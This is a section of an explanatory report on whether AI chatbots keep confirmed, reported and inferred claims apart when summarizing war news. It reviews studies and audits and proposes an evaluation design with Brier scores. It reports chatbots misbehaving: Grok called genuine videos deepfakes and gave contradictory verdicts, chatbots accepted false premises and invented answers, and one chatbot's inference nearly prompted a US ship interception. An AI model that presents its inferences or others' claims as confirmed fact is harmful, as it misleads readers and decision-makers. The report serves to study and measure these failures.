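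Stronger wording can have much larger effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it followed "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These were trivia questions, where people have little reason to prefer one answer. Someone with a strong view about a war may not drop it so easily.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports another experiment, in which people used a chatbot to compare products. On a task where the model tended to make mistakes, 26% got the right answer without highlighting. This rose to 53% when the system highlighted low-confidence information, and to 58% when it highlighted both high- and low-confidence information. On routine tasks, where the model was reliable, highlighting made little difference. Unlike Kim and colleagues'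 random hedges, these warnings appeared where the model was unreliable.

More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked a model's uncertainty token by token, in larger units, or for the whole answer. People who saw the token-by-token display agreed with the model more and were surer of their own answers than people who saw uncertainty marked in larger units. None of the displays significantly changed people's reported confidence in the model's answers. A developer who only asked users how much they trusted the system would have missed the change in how much they agreed with it.

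### When readers doubt too much

Hedges also make people reject correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the hedge changes accuracy by 15(1 − *p*) − 12*p* points, so it helps only when *p* is below about 56%. For first-person hedges, with a gain of about 8 points and a loss of 3, the limit is about 73%.

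These limits come from small differences in one medical experiment, so developers should not build them into a model. The reasoning behind them applies better to conflict summaries than the numbers do. Hedging helps when a claim is shaky but does damage when the claim is well supported.

A label on the whole answer has a similar problem. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that readers doubted headlines with that label even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Readers assumed AI had produced the story without human involvement. A chatbot's standing notice that it "can make mistakes" might make readers doubt its confirmed claims as well as its guesses, although a reader who sees the notice every day may stop noticing it.

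Labelling only some claims can mislead readers about the rest. A systematic review, *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, describes the *implied truth effect*, in which warnings on some false headlines make headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers can't tell whether an unmarked headline passed a check or was never checked. If a summary flags the death toll as unverified but gives the cause without comment, the cause may look confirmed. A model can avoid this by naming who checked each confirmed claim and saying which claims nobody has checked.

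General doubt is also useful to people who want to hide something. A government that can't persuade the public of its own account may settle for making people doubt every account, which lets it dismiss genuine footage of an attack as fake. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) quotes a US counter-intelligence official who expects that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect." Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that cheap AI tools were already undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. These are the opinions of officials who work to counter deception campaigns, and they don't measure how far public doubt has spread or who has gained from it.

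Chatbots can add to this doubt on their own, as Grok did when it called videos of Benjamin Netanyahu deepfakes. A blanket sentence such as "both sides spread disinformation, so nothing can be trusted" has much the same effect, and it favours whichever side the evidence would damage more. A model can be just as cautious by limiting the doubt to a particular claim: "NPR has verified that the video shows the hospital, but the video does not show who fired."

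## Do AI summaries keep confirmed, reported and inferred claims apart?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and learned that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

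CNN published this account on 18 September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relies on anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes the passage that gives the source counts.

| Detail | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
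| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military planes were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not determine this |

The Pentagon did not confirm any of this. According to Raw Story, it declined to comment to CNN, as did Special Operations Command Pacific, whose intelligence the analyst had used. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports instead that neither responded. In *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, Ornedo (2026) reported that a Defense Department official told the Daily Beast the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The incident is therefore a reported claim from a handful of people whom readers can't identify.

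### How an inference became an intelligence report

If CNN's sources are right, the distinction between what was confirmed, reported and inferred about the cargo was lost in stages. The analyst started with intelligence about the ship's manifest, which is the carrier's own declaration of its cargo. A carrier smuggling weapons parts would have good reason to falsify it.

The analyst put this intelligence into a chatbot. According to ynet, which gives the fullest account of the steps, the system combined open sources with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo. The claim about nuclear components was therefore the chatbot's inference. Combining the sources also made it harder to tell material from public websites apart from intercepts. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot hedged its answer or listed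 its sources, so it may have included a warning that the analyst later removed.

The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. This was probably the most damaging step, because commanders are used to trusting that format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, noted that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers could no longer tell that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion.

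Once the report circulated, its claim appeared to recipients to come from an intelligence command. A unit that repeated the claim in its own briefing would have looked like a second source. Officials found the problem only when they traced the claim to its origin, and by then, according to two of CNN's sources, planes were in the air. UN investigators trace claims to their origin before they count a death.

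Two or three more sentences might have prompted that check much earlier. The real report is secret, so this version is only an illustration:

> An AI chatbot has identified part of the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons program. It used intelligence about the ship's manifest, public information and intercepted communications. No analyst has checked the identification, and nobody has inspected the cargo.

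The identification is still wrong in this version. But a commander who read it would know to find someone who could check the chatbot's work before boarding a Chinese ship, even if that meant waiting an hour.

US analysts already have rules that should produce something like this separation. Directive 203 tells them to distinguish judgments from underlying information, and Directive 206 tells them to describe their sources. It isn't clear that either directive covered this report, which a military command may have treated as operational reporting. Software can also fill in a report template perfectly when nobody has met the standards behind it. Ornedo reports that, according to CNN's sources, agencies use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

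Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate and wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors" (quoted in IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). No agency could guarantee that, just as none could guarantee reports free of human error. A rule that analysts must label every inference an AI system has made would be easier to follow and audit, and it would have helped in this case.

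The senators also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, this was a different kind of failure, because the data may once have been correct. IANS noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish either incident.

### How other outlets retold CNN's story

Other outlets dropped or changed some of the attributions in CNN's report when they summarized it. ynet wrote that four sources had described armed personnel preparing to board and aircraft already in the air. In CNN's text, four sources described the plans, but only two described the boarding party and two the planes. The Daily Beast's headline stated as fact that the Pentagon's AI strategy had almost started a war with China, and the line below it credited "insiders" with an assessment that CNN had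 attributed to one person. Slashdot's headline, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), also dropped the attribution, but the post quoted CNN at length and kept the source counts.

The outlets also disagree about where the analyst worked. Raw Story says the analyst was at Special Operations Command Pacific, while ynet says the analyst was at Special Operations Command and worked with information from the Pacific command.

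Other retellings were more careful. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, attributes the account to CNN, describes the four sources as anonymous and notes that CNN did not specify the real cargo. The senators also referred to "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination".

Journalists and editors themselves blur the line between confirmed, reported and inferred claims, and chatbots retrieve these articles. A model that found only ynet's version would report that four people had described planes in the air, and its summary would match its source. One that found all of these articles might count half a dozen outlets as agreeing, when they all depend on CNN.

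### Attribution drift

*Attribution drift* is the change of "X said that Y" into plain "Y" when a person or system summarizes a text. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, also found this in chatbots' writing while testing whether AI tools could help reporters work through many documents.

Researchers collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They loaded 10, 100 or all 300 into ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents and cites them. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. They then asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about testimony and data in particular court cases. One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence for hallucinations, meaning statements that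 the documents did not support.

Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one error. The tools rarely invented people or misstated numbers. More often they presented a source's claim as fact. A senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Some answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. Readers might take such phrases for caution, but they need to know whose view it is to judge the claim.

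The tools also added inferences, such as describing a filing as intended for legal practitioners or an article as written for a general audience when the text did not specify an audience. In one of the most serious cases, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, a connection that did not appear in the document it cited. Because this inference came with a citation, a reader would reasonably take it for a reported claim.

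The 30% covers every kind of hallucination, not just attribution drift, and the researchers did not publish a separate count for lost attributions. The true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45% even if the 40 answers were independent, and they weren't, because they all came from the same five questions. Only one person annotated the answers, and some of the decisions must have been close, since a fair paraphrase is hard to tell from an unsupported characterization. The researchers call their results directional. The study does show that attribution drift occurs even when a tool has the right documents, so better search alone won't prevent it.

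Summaries may lose attributions because they are tempting to cut when shortening a text. Without its first five words, "Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry says an Israeli strike hit the hospital" becomes "An Israeli strike hit the hospital", which is still a good sentence and still seems to contain the news. Hagar and colleagues did not vary the length of the answers, so their study doesn't show how much of the drift comes from compression and how much from a habit of writing in a confident tone.

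Repeated summarizing makes the problem worse. Suppose each rewrite keeps an attribution 90% of the time. The attribution would survive three rewrites 73% of the time, and five only 59%. News about a war often goes through several rewrites, from a ministry's statement to a wire story, a newspaper article, a website's digest and a chatbot's answer. An attribution dropped early is also very hard to restore, because a model given only the digest has no sign that it was there.

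Requiring citations seems to help. NotebookLM, which cites its sources, hallucinated about a third as often as the other two tools, though all three showed attribution drift. The tools worked in different ways and the sample was small, so the citations may not explain the difference. Even with a citation, readers have to open the source to find an attribution that the summary lost.

### When the search finds the wrong page

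Stanford HAI's finding that the best systems get more than 90% of same-day questions right comes from the largest recent test of chatbots on breaking news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the test for 14 days in February 2026 and reported it in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day they took articles from six BBC services (English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 questions per service. Six chatbots with web search then answered the same 2,100 questions, each with five options.

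Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also generated the questions, so the order at the very top means little. These are still good results for events that were hours old, and the researchers describe them as a large advance on earlier systems.

On 6 April, the researchers gave the chatbots a day's questions both with five answer options and without any, as when people ask about a war. Without the options, accuracy across 850 pairs of answers fell from 86.9% to about 70%, and the strongest systems lost 11 to 13 points. Real questions are probably harder still, because the test questions included the date and asked for one precise detail.

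Suzgun and colleagues also sorted the 1,497 wrong multiple-choice answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the right topic but with different details. These retrieval problems account for 71.5% of the errors. The shares are approximate, because three language models did the sorting and all chose the same cause in only 54.5% of cases, but retrieval was by far the most common problem.

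One example concerns Indian merchant sailors. A BBC Hindi article put them at 7% of the world's seafaring workforce, while English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%. Chatbots that answered from the English reports were marked wrong, but the test doesn't establish that 7% is correct. The chatbots' mistake was to give one source's number as though it were the only one. "BBC Hindi reports 7%, but English-language maritime reports say 10–12%" would have been right whichever number is correct. Summaries should also attribute conflicting death tolls to their sources in this way.

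In a war, the pages a chatbot uses can also determine whose claims the reader sees. For questions in Arabic, GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera, and most of its other regional citations went to two Egyptian newspapers and the Arabic service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, more often than any other chatbot in the test. Claude never cited it and GPT-5 hardly ever did, probably because the BBC restricts automated access to its site and some companies comply. Both could still answer most of the questions, but they had to rely on other sources' versions of the facts. If one of those sources had dropped "officials say", the chatbot would have had no way to detect the omission.

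Readers can't tell which answers to trust by counting links. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them in nearly every answer and came fifth. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship between how often a chatbot cites sources and how accurate it is, but a link by itself shows only that the model found a page or, at best, that the claim was reported.

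Poor retrieval is a particular problem in the first hours of a conflict, when the right page may not exist yet. BBC articles are unusually easy to find and follow consistent editorial standards. The first posts about an explosion have neither advantage, so the accuracy that Suzgun and colleagues measured is probably close to the best case.

### When the question already contains the claim

At 9:50 p.m. on the night of the al-Ahli explosion, many people would have asked a chatbot "Why did Israel bomb the hospital?" rather than "Who bombed the hospital?" A model that answers with possible motives treats the health ministry's accusation as established. Because the answer never states the accusation, a fact-checker could check every sentence and find nothing false.

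Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots questions about real news events with a detail changed, as if the user had misremembered the story. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. The most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time and made up an answer to fit it.

Noticing a false premise and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. The chatbot that noticed the most false premises, at 80%, ranked second in accuracy on these questions. The most accurate chatbot noticed only 59%, but did well because its search so often found the correct facts. Noticing matters more when an event is disputed, because even good search can't find an answer that isn't on any page.

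The altered details in this test were false, and an article online contradicted them. Claims in the first hours of a war are usually unverified, and a search may return only pages that agree with the user. A model that checks only for contradictions would then accept the premise. It also has to check whether anyone has confirmed the premise, and this study did not test that.

When a question assumes something unconfirmed, the model can correct the premise in two sentences: "Nobody has established that Israel hit the hospital. Gaza's health ministry says it did, and Israel's military says it is checking." It can then answer whatever part of the question still makes sense. The model doesn't need to do this if the premise is already confirmed.

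### Chatbots on claims about wars

Several organizations have tested chatbots directly on claims about wars, which is more relevant here than tests on TikTok documents or a general sample of BBC stories. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts on X to see how Grok handled verification requests. When asked repeatedly about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had drawn millions of views, Grok sometimes denied that the airport had been destroyed and sometimes confirmed that strikes had damaged it, occasionally within the same minute. In some answers it blamed a missile from Yemen, and in others it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

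Each of those answers gave the video a definite status, so a user who asked once had no sign that the next user would be told the opposite. Asking several times would have exposed the problem, but few people do that when they want to know whether an airport has been hit. Grok should have said that it could not tell whether the video was real. Factnameh found a similar problem with footage from the 2026 war, so it persisted through at least some updates.

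Full Fact counted 39 major errors in its 2026 test of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and Google and OpenAI objected to its findings. Some answers improved once Full Fact's own fact checks were online, which fits Suzgun and colleagues' evidence that most errors begin with what the search returns. Others did not improve, which suggests that a chatbot may fail to find a correct page or to follow it.

NPR and NewsGuard got a more favourable result in August 2026, when they tested chatbots and search engines on foreign propaganda and the chatbots failed less often. The comparison is fair because many people would otherwise use a search engine. But search engines have the advantage of showing each claim under the name of the site that published it, so readers can see when a headline comes from a state news agency. A chatbot that puts the same claim in its own words has to name the source itself.

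All three tests mainly measure whether chatbots recognize false claims. This is related to keeping confirmed, reported and inferred claims apart, but it is easier to score because the fact-checkers already know the answer. A chatbot could do very well on all three tests and still be unable to tell readers which claims in the day's news anyone has checked.

### Which audits measure claim status

The broadest audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), comes closer to answering this question. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists checked whether each answer was accurate, was properly sourced, gave enough context and distinguished opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were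 the most common, and 31% of answers had serious ones, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%.

On these figures, an audit that checked only accuracy would have missed much of what the journalists objected to. The 31% includes both links that don't support their sentences and sentences that don't say who made a claim, so it doesn't measure attribution drift alone. A link can fail to support a sentence even when the wording is careful. The journalists worked for organizations whose reporting the assistants use, often without payment, so they had reasons to be strict. That doesn't make them wrong about missing attributions, which journalists are trained to spot.

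| Audit | What it scored | Does it measure claim status? | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagar and colleagues | Statements that the documents don't support | Partly; it describes lost attributions and added inferences but does not count them separately | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, mid-2025 |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Correct answers about same-day news | Barely | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini |
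| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Accuracy, sourcing, opinion and context | Partly; its sourcing score includes missing attributions | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, 2025 |
| Digital Forensic Research Lab | Grok's attempts to verify war claims | No; accuracy and consistency | Grok, June 2025 |
| Full Fact | Errors about claims it was checking | No; mainly accuracy | Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, 2026 |
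| NPR and NewsGuard | Handling of foreign propaganda | No; mainly accuracy | Chatbots and search engines, August 2026 |

"Barely" is a judgment about the questions Suzgun and colleagues asked, but three of their smaller error categories do involve claim status. In 8.2% of errors, the chatbot overrode retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, in effect replacing a reported claim with an inferred one. In 4.5%, it attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place. In 1.5%, it dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as by treating a "proposed" law as an "enacted" one.

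The last figure is weak evidence about how often chatbots lose qualifiers, because most of the questions asked for a number, name, place or quotation. A chatbot that picks the right option has not written a summary, so it has had little opportunity to drop a qualifier. One question was about how many detainees were moved from Syria to Iraq, a figure that came from a spokesman, Saad Maan. A correct answer doesn't show whether the chatbot would have named him if a user had asked what was happening in Syria.

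These audits show that assistants lose attributions and add unsupported conclusions, but don't establish how often a current assistant does either when it summarizes a war. None of the audits classified a summary's claims as confirmed, reported or inferred, then checked each label.

Most of the systems in the table are also out of date. Companies have replaced the models that Hagar and colleagues tested and all six from the February 2026 study, and the European Broadcasting Union's figures are from 2025, so neither 30% nor 45% can be taken as the error rate of an assistant in December 2026. The causes of the errors are more likely than the rates to have persisted, because newer models still have to shorten what they read, depend on the pages their searches return and answer questions from people who have already decided who fired.

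## How can a model's stated confidence be tested while the facts are still changing?

An evaluator can check whether a summary correctly labels each claim as confirmed, reported or inferred before anyone knows which claims will prove true, because the right label depends only on the evidence available at the time. The design below starts with these labels, then adds scores for probabilities and for what readers end up believing.

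### Freezing the pages

The evaluator picks an event and several times after it, such as three hours, one day and one week. At each time, the evaluator saves every relevant page, including its pictures and publication time. All the models then summarize the same saved pages, so any differences between the summaries come from the models' writing rather than their searches.

The evaluator has to save news pages when they first appear because newsrooms edit them later. The Reuters story *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) now opens with a note that Reuters removed a reference to an Iranian commander from the eighth paragraph. Someone who downloaded the story after the correction would be testing models on a sentence that the story's first readers never saw.

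In a second version of the test, each model runs its own search and the evaluator saves the results. Most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues categorized began with retrieval, so a model could do well when given saved pages but badly in real use. Comparing the two versions shows how much of a model's error comes from its search.

### Splitting a summary into single claims

One sentence can contain claims with different statuses, which a single label for the whole sentence would hide. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. In a video caption, the Canadian outlet Global News described the 3 March funeral for the victims of "what Iran says was an Israeli-U.S. strike", which it said had "claimed over 150 lives". The caption contains at least three claims: that a funeral took place, that Israel and the United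 States carried out the strike, and that more than 150 people died. Global News attributed the second claim to Iran but gave no source for the third.

Two groups of annotators then label the claims separately. The first group gets each claim in bare form, such as "More than 150 people died", and labels its status using only the saved pages. They shouldn't see the summary, because confident wording could influence them. The second group sees only the summary and labels the status its wording conveys, treating "officials say" as a sign of a reported claim and a plain statement as a sign of a confirmed one. If the summary states a confirmed claim without naming who checked it, the evaluator records that as a separate, smaller fault.

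### Overstated and understated claims

Comparing the two sets of labels reveals two kinds of error. A summary *overstates* a claim when its wording conveys a stronger status than the pages support, for instance by stating a ministry's accusation as fact or attributing the model's own inference to a source. It *understates* a claim when it presents a confirmed fact as an allegation.

Headline writers overstate claims too. The IBTimes UK headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an official finding about Minab, but the article's description says only that an unreleased review "reportedly found" three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on an AI system made by the software company Palantir. A model that repeated the headline would present a reported claim about one of three factors as the Pentagon's stated conclusion.

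The next table shows invented results for a model whose summaries contain 60 claims.

| Status that the wording conveys | Confirmed on the pages | Reported on the pages | Inferred by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Reported | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| Inferred | 0 | 0 | 3 |

This model gets 45 of the 60 claims right, or 75%. It overstates 13 and understates 2. Suppose a second model attributes everything on the pages to a source, even when someone has confirmed it, and always marks its own inferences. It gets 40 right, or 67%, and all 20 of its errors are understatements. Publishing only the percentages would make the first model look better, although it is much more likely to present an unchecked accusation as fact.

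Overstated and understated claims cause different harms. People may act on an overstated claim, as US commanders nearly did with the chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship, and a later correction won't fully undo its influence. An understated claim often delays the reader only a little, but it can also help a guilty party deny something that investigators have established. Overstatement is usually the greater danger in the first hours, when few claims have independent support and people are making urgent decisions. Understatement matters more as evidence accumulates. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of overstated and understated claims separately for each point in time, and let users weigh them.

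An error count doesn't capture omissions. A summary containing only "There was an explosion" has no errors but is nearly useless. Before the test, annotators should list the claims a good summary of the saved pages would include, so that the evaluator can also report how many of those claims each model covered.

### Repeating the test at later hours

US intelligence analysts must explain how their judgments have changed, and an evaluator can test models on the same skill. Annotators compare two sets of pages saved at different times and list the differences. For the al-Ahli hospital explosion, the list for the first day would include Israel's accusation against Islamic Jihad, the health ministry's revised toll of 471 and NPR's verification of the videos. The evaluator then counts how many of these changes each summary mentions and how many false ones it contains.

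Testers should give some models their earlier answer and withhold it from others, because most chatbot users start a new conversation. A summary that gives 471 deaths without mentioning the earlier figure of 500 is accurate, but someone who read 500 the night before can't tell whether the ministry revised it or the new figure came from a different source.

The evaluator should also check that the model's stated confidence in a claim stays the same when no relevant evidence has changed. One way is to add five news stories that only repeat a ministry statement the model already has. If the summary's wording becomes firmer, the model has counted the repetition as new evidence.

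### The Brier score

When a model gives probabilities and the facts later become clear, the evaluator can use the *Brier score*. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim proved true or 0 if it proved false, and square the result. The score is the average across all the claims:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the model gives claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if that claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three models assess the same ten claims, seven of which prove true.

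| Model's probabilities | Working | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for every claim | (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 | 0.2725 |
| 70% for every claim | (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven true claims, 20% for the three false ones | (7 × 0.10² + 3 × 0.20²) / 10 | 0.019 |

The first model is so overconfident that it would have scored better by assigning 50% to every claim. The second is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the claims it rated 70% likely proved true, but its numbers don't help readers tell the true claims from the false ones. The third is slightly underconfident, because all of the claims it rated 90% likely proved true and none of those it rated 20% likely did. Its score is still about eleven times better than the second model's.

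The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell true claims from false ones. To separate the two, an evaluator groups the claims by the probability the model gave them. The *calibration error* is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that proved true, averaged across all the claims. *Discrimination* is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, averaged in the same way. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a constant that depends only on the overall share of true claims. In this example, the constant is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

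| Model | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every claim | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.2725 |
| 70% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 |
| 90% or 20% | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.019 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.019 |

The problems these two numbers measure need different remedies. A developer can often fix the first model by making its probabilities less extreme. Rescaling can't help the second model, because that model gives every claim the same probability. It needs better evidence, or has to make better use of the evidence it has.

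Models must assess the same list of claims, because a model that chooses its own can improve its score by adding easy ones. If the first model added ten obviously true claims at 99% each, its score would improve from 0.2725 to about 0.136, even though it would be just as overconfident about the original ten.

Ten claims are also far too few for a reliable test. If one of the third model's 90% claims had proved false, its score would have risen from 0.019 to 0.099. Even if a perfectly calibrated model made 100 independent claims at 70% confidence, anywhere from 61 to 79 of them could easily prove true. Claims about one explosion aren't independent, since establishing who fired can settle a dozen of them at once. An evaluator therefore needs many claims drawn from many events.

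### Asking readers what they now believe

"The ministry said 500 died" is accurate whatever the real toll was. A summary of such sentences could report every claim's status correctly, and it can't be given a Brier score because it contains no probabilities. Readers might still come away convinced that 500 people died, so the evaluator has to ask them what they believe.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to read one of the summaries or none at all. Everyone would then estimate how likely it is that at least 500 people died, and say who gave that figure and whether anyone independent had checked it. The group without a summary would show what people already believed from headlines and social media. Asking again a week later would show whether readers remembered the claim but forgot that nobody had checked it.

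If the facts later become clear, the evaluator can score the readers' own probabilities with the Brier formula. Band and colleagues trained their model on a similar principle, using a different score. If the facts stay unclear, another group can spend an hour reading all the saved pages and then answer the same questions. Suppose this group puts the chance of at least 500 deaths at 45% on average, while people who read a summary put it at 75%. The summary probably misled its readers, perhaps by opening with the figure, even if it attributed the figure correctly. The group that read all the pages may be wrong too, but a good summary should leave people believing roughly what they would have believed after reading everything.

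The sample should include supporters of both sides. Otherwise a summary could look harmless on average while pushing one side's supporters much further from the evidence.

### What the US rating scale shows about annotators

US intelligence agencies have a method for scoring written analysis. The rating scale, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, doesn't appear to be publicly available, but van Gelder of the SWARM Project, a research group, describes it in a blog post. The scale covers nine standards, including how well a product describes its sources, expresses uncertainty, separates information from judgments and explains changes. Raters score eight of them from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The ninth, accuracy, has three unnumbered levels. Two raters agree on an evaluation, and a third checks it.

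Nobody outside the agencies had published research on the scale's reliability before the SWARM Project began studying it in 2017. The group found that individual raters agreed poorly, but combining the ratings of three people who had worked independently raised agreement to a reasonable level. This supports using at least three annotators per claim, though it doesn't show how well the official process works, because the agencies' first two raters discuss their evaluation.

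Raters in the study also said that the scale encouraged box-ticking. For example, a tired rater judging whether a report separated information from assumptions could reward it for making some such distinctions without checking that they were right. A chatbot that put "reportedly" in every sentence might do well with that rater. Labelling single claims makes this harder, because each label has to match something on the saved pages.

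A high total score can hide a serious failure. Van Gelder notes that adding up the eight numbered standards would give a maximum of 24. A report with top marks on seven and zero for separating information from judgments would still get 21, or 87.5%. He prefers rules that set a minimum for the most important standards. For conflict summaries, one such rule could fail any summary that overstates the certainty about who was responsible for an attack, however well it does on everything else.

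The raw percentage of claims on which annotators agree can be misleading too. In the first hours of a war, nearly every claim is reported rather than confirmed or inferred, so two annotators who hardly read the pages would often choose the same label. Suppose each of them labels 80% of claims as reported, 10% as confirmed and 10% as inferred. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 66% of claims (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 85%, they have achieved (85 − 66) / (100 − 66), or 56%, of the possible improvement over chance. This figure is called *Cohen's kappa*, and evaluators should publish it alongside the raw percentage.

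Annotators may disagree because a claim is ambiguous. In *UN Report*, an article on the news site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) wrote that a UN mission had concluded that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building" in Minab. The passages he quotes from the mission's report describe "recklessness" and failures to verify the target. An annotator could accept his sentence because the mission found that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, or reject it because readers will think that the attackers knew children were inside. Splitting the sentence into "The United States aimed at the building" and "The United States knew it was a working school" would resolve most of the disagreement. If three annotators still disagree after a claim is split, the evaluator should report it separately and not penalize a model for either label.

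### Existing benchmarks for crises

CrisisFACTS is probably the closest existing task to the one described here. The Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, ran it in 2022 and 2023. Systems receive timestamped tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts, and news articles about a disaster. For each day of each event, the systems produce a list of facts with importance scores (*Combining Deep Neural Reranking and Unsupervised Extraction for Multi-Query Focused Summarization*, 2023). B and colleagues compare the task to that of an analyst at FEMA, the US disaster agency, who has to report on an ongoing fire or flood.

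The timestamps, daily reports and fixed questions, which reflect what emergency responders want to know, would suit a test of conflict summaries. But the eight events of 2022 listed in *DQNC2S* (2024) are wildfires, hurricanes and a flood. A conflict summary may also have to address uncertainty about who carried out an attack and denials of responsibility, which don't arise with a hurricane.

One of the task's main measures is comprehensiveness, or how much of the important information a system found. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) reports that a Llama-based system averaged about 16 out of 100 on the ten events of 2023, twice the average for all entries. These systems are far out of date, but the measure would still help catch omissions. It gives no credit for saying that a fact is unconfirmed, so a model could score well by stating every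 claim without qualification.

Human raters for *CrisisLTLSum* (2022), a benchmark of timelines of local emergencies, scored summaries from 1 to 5 on how closely they matched the timeline. The top score required that a summary have no "misleading implications", which would rule out some summaries that omit who made a claim. But a summary that accurately repeated a false timeline would still get the top score.

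Benchmarks with conflicting sources are more relevant to wars. They check whether a model's answer mentions the disagreement or picks one version without saying so. The Minab death toll would make a good test item. In a UN debate in March, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "a reported 168" dead, according to Arab News' *UN demands 'justice' after Iran school strike*. In the same debate, the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organization, said the attack had killed "at least 175 people". Later figures were lower. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

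The answer key for the death toll should require dates and sources, as in "Minab's prosecutor counts 156 dead and independent investigators count 157, while some speakers at the UN gave higher figures in March." A key that accepted only 156 would penalize a model for mentioning the count of 157, while one that rewarded any mention of disagreement would let a model give the March figures the same weight as the later ones.

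### Full Fact's before-and-after questions

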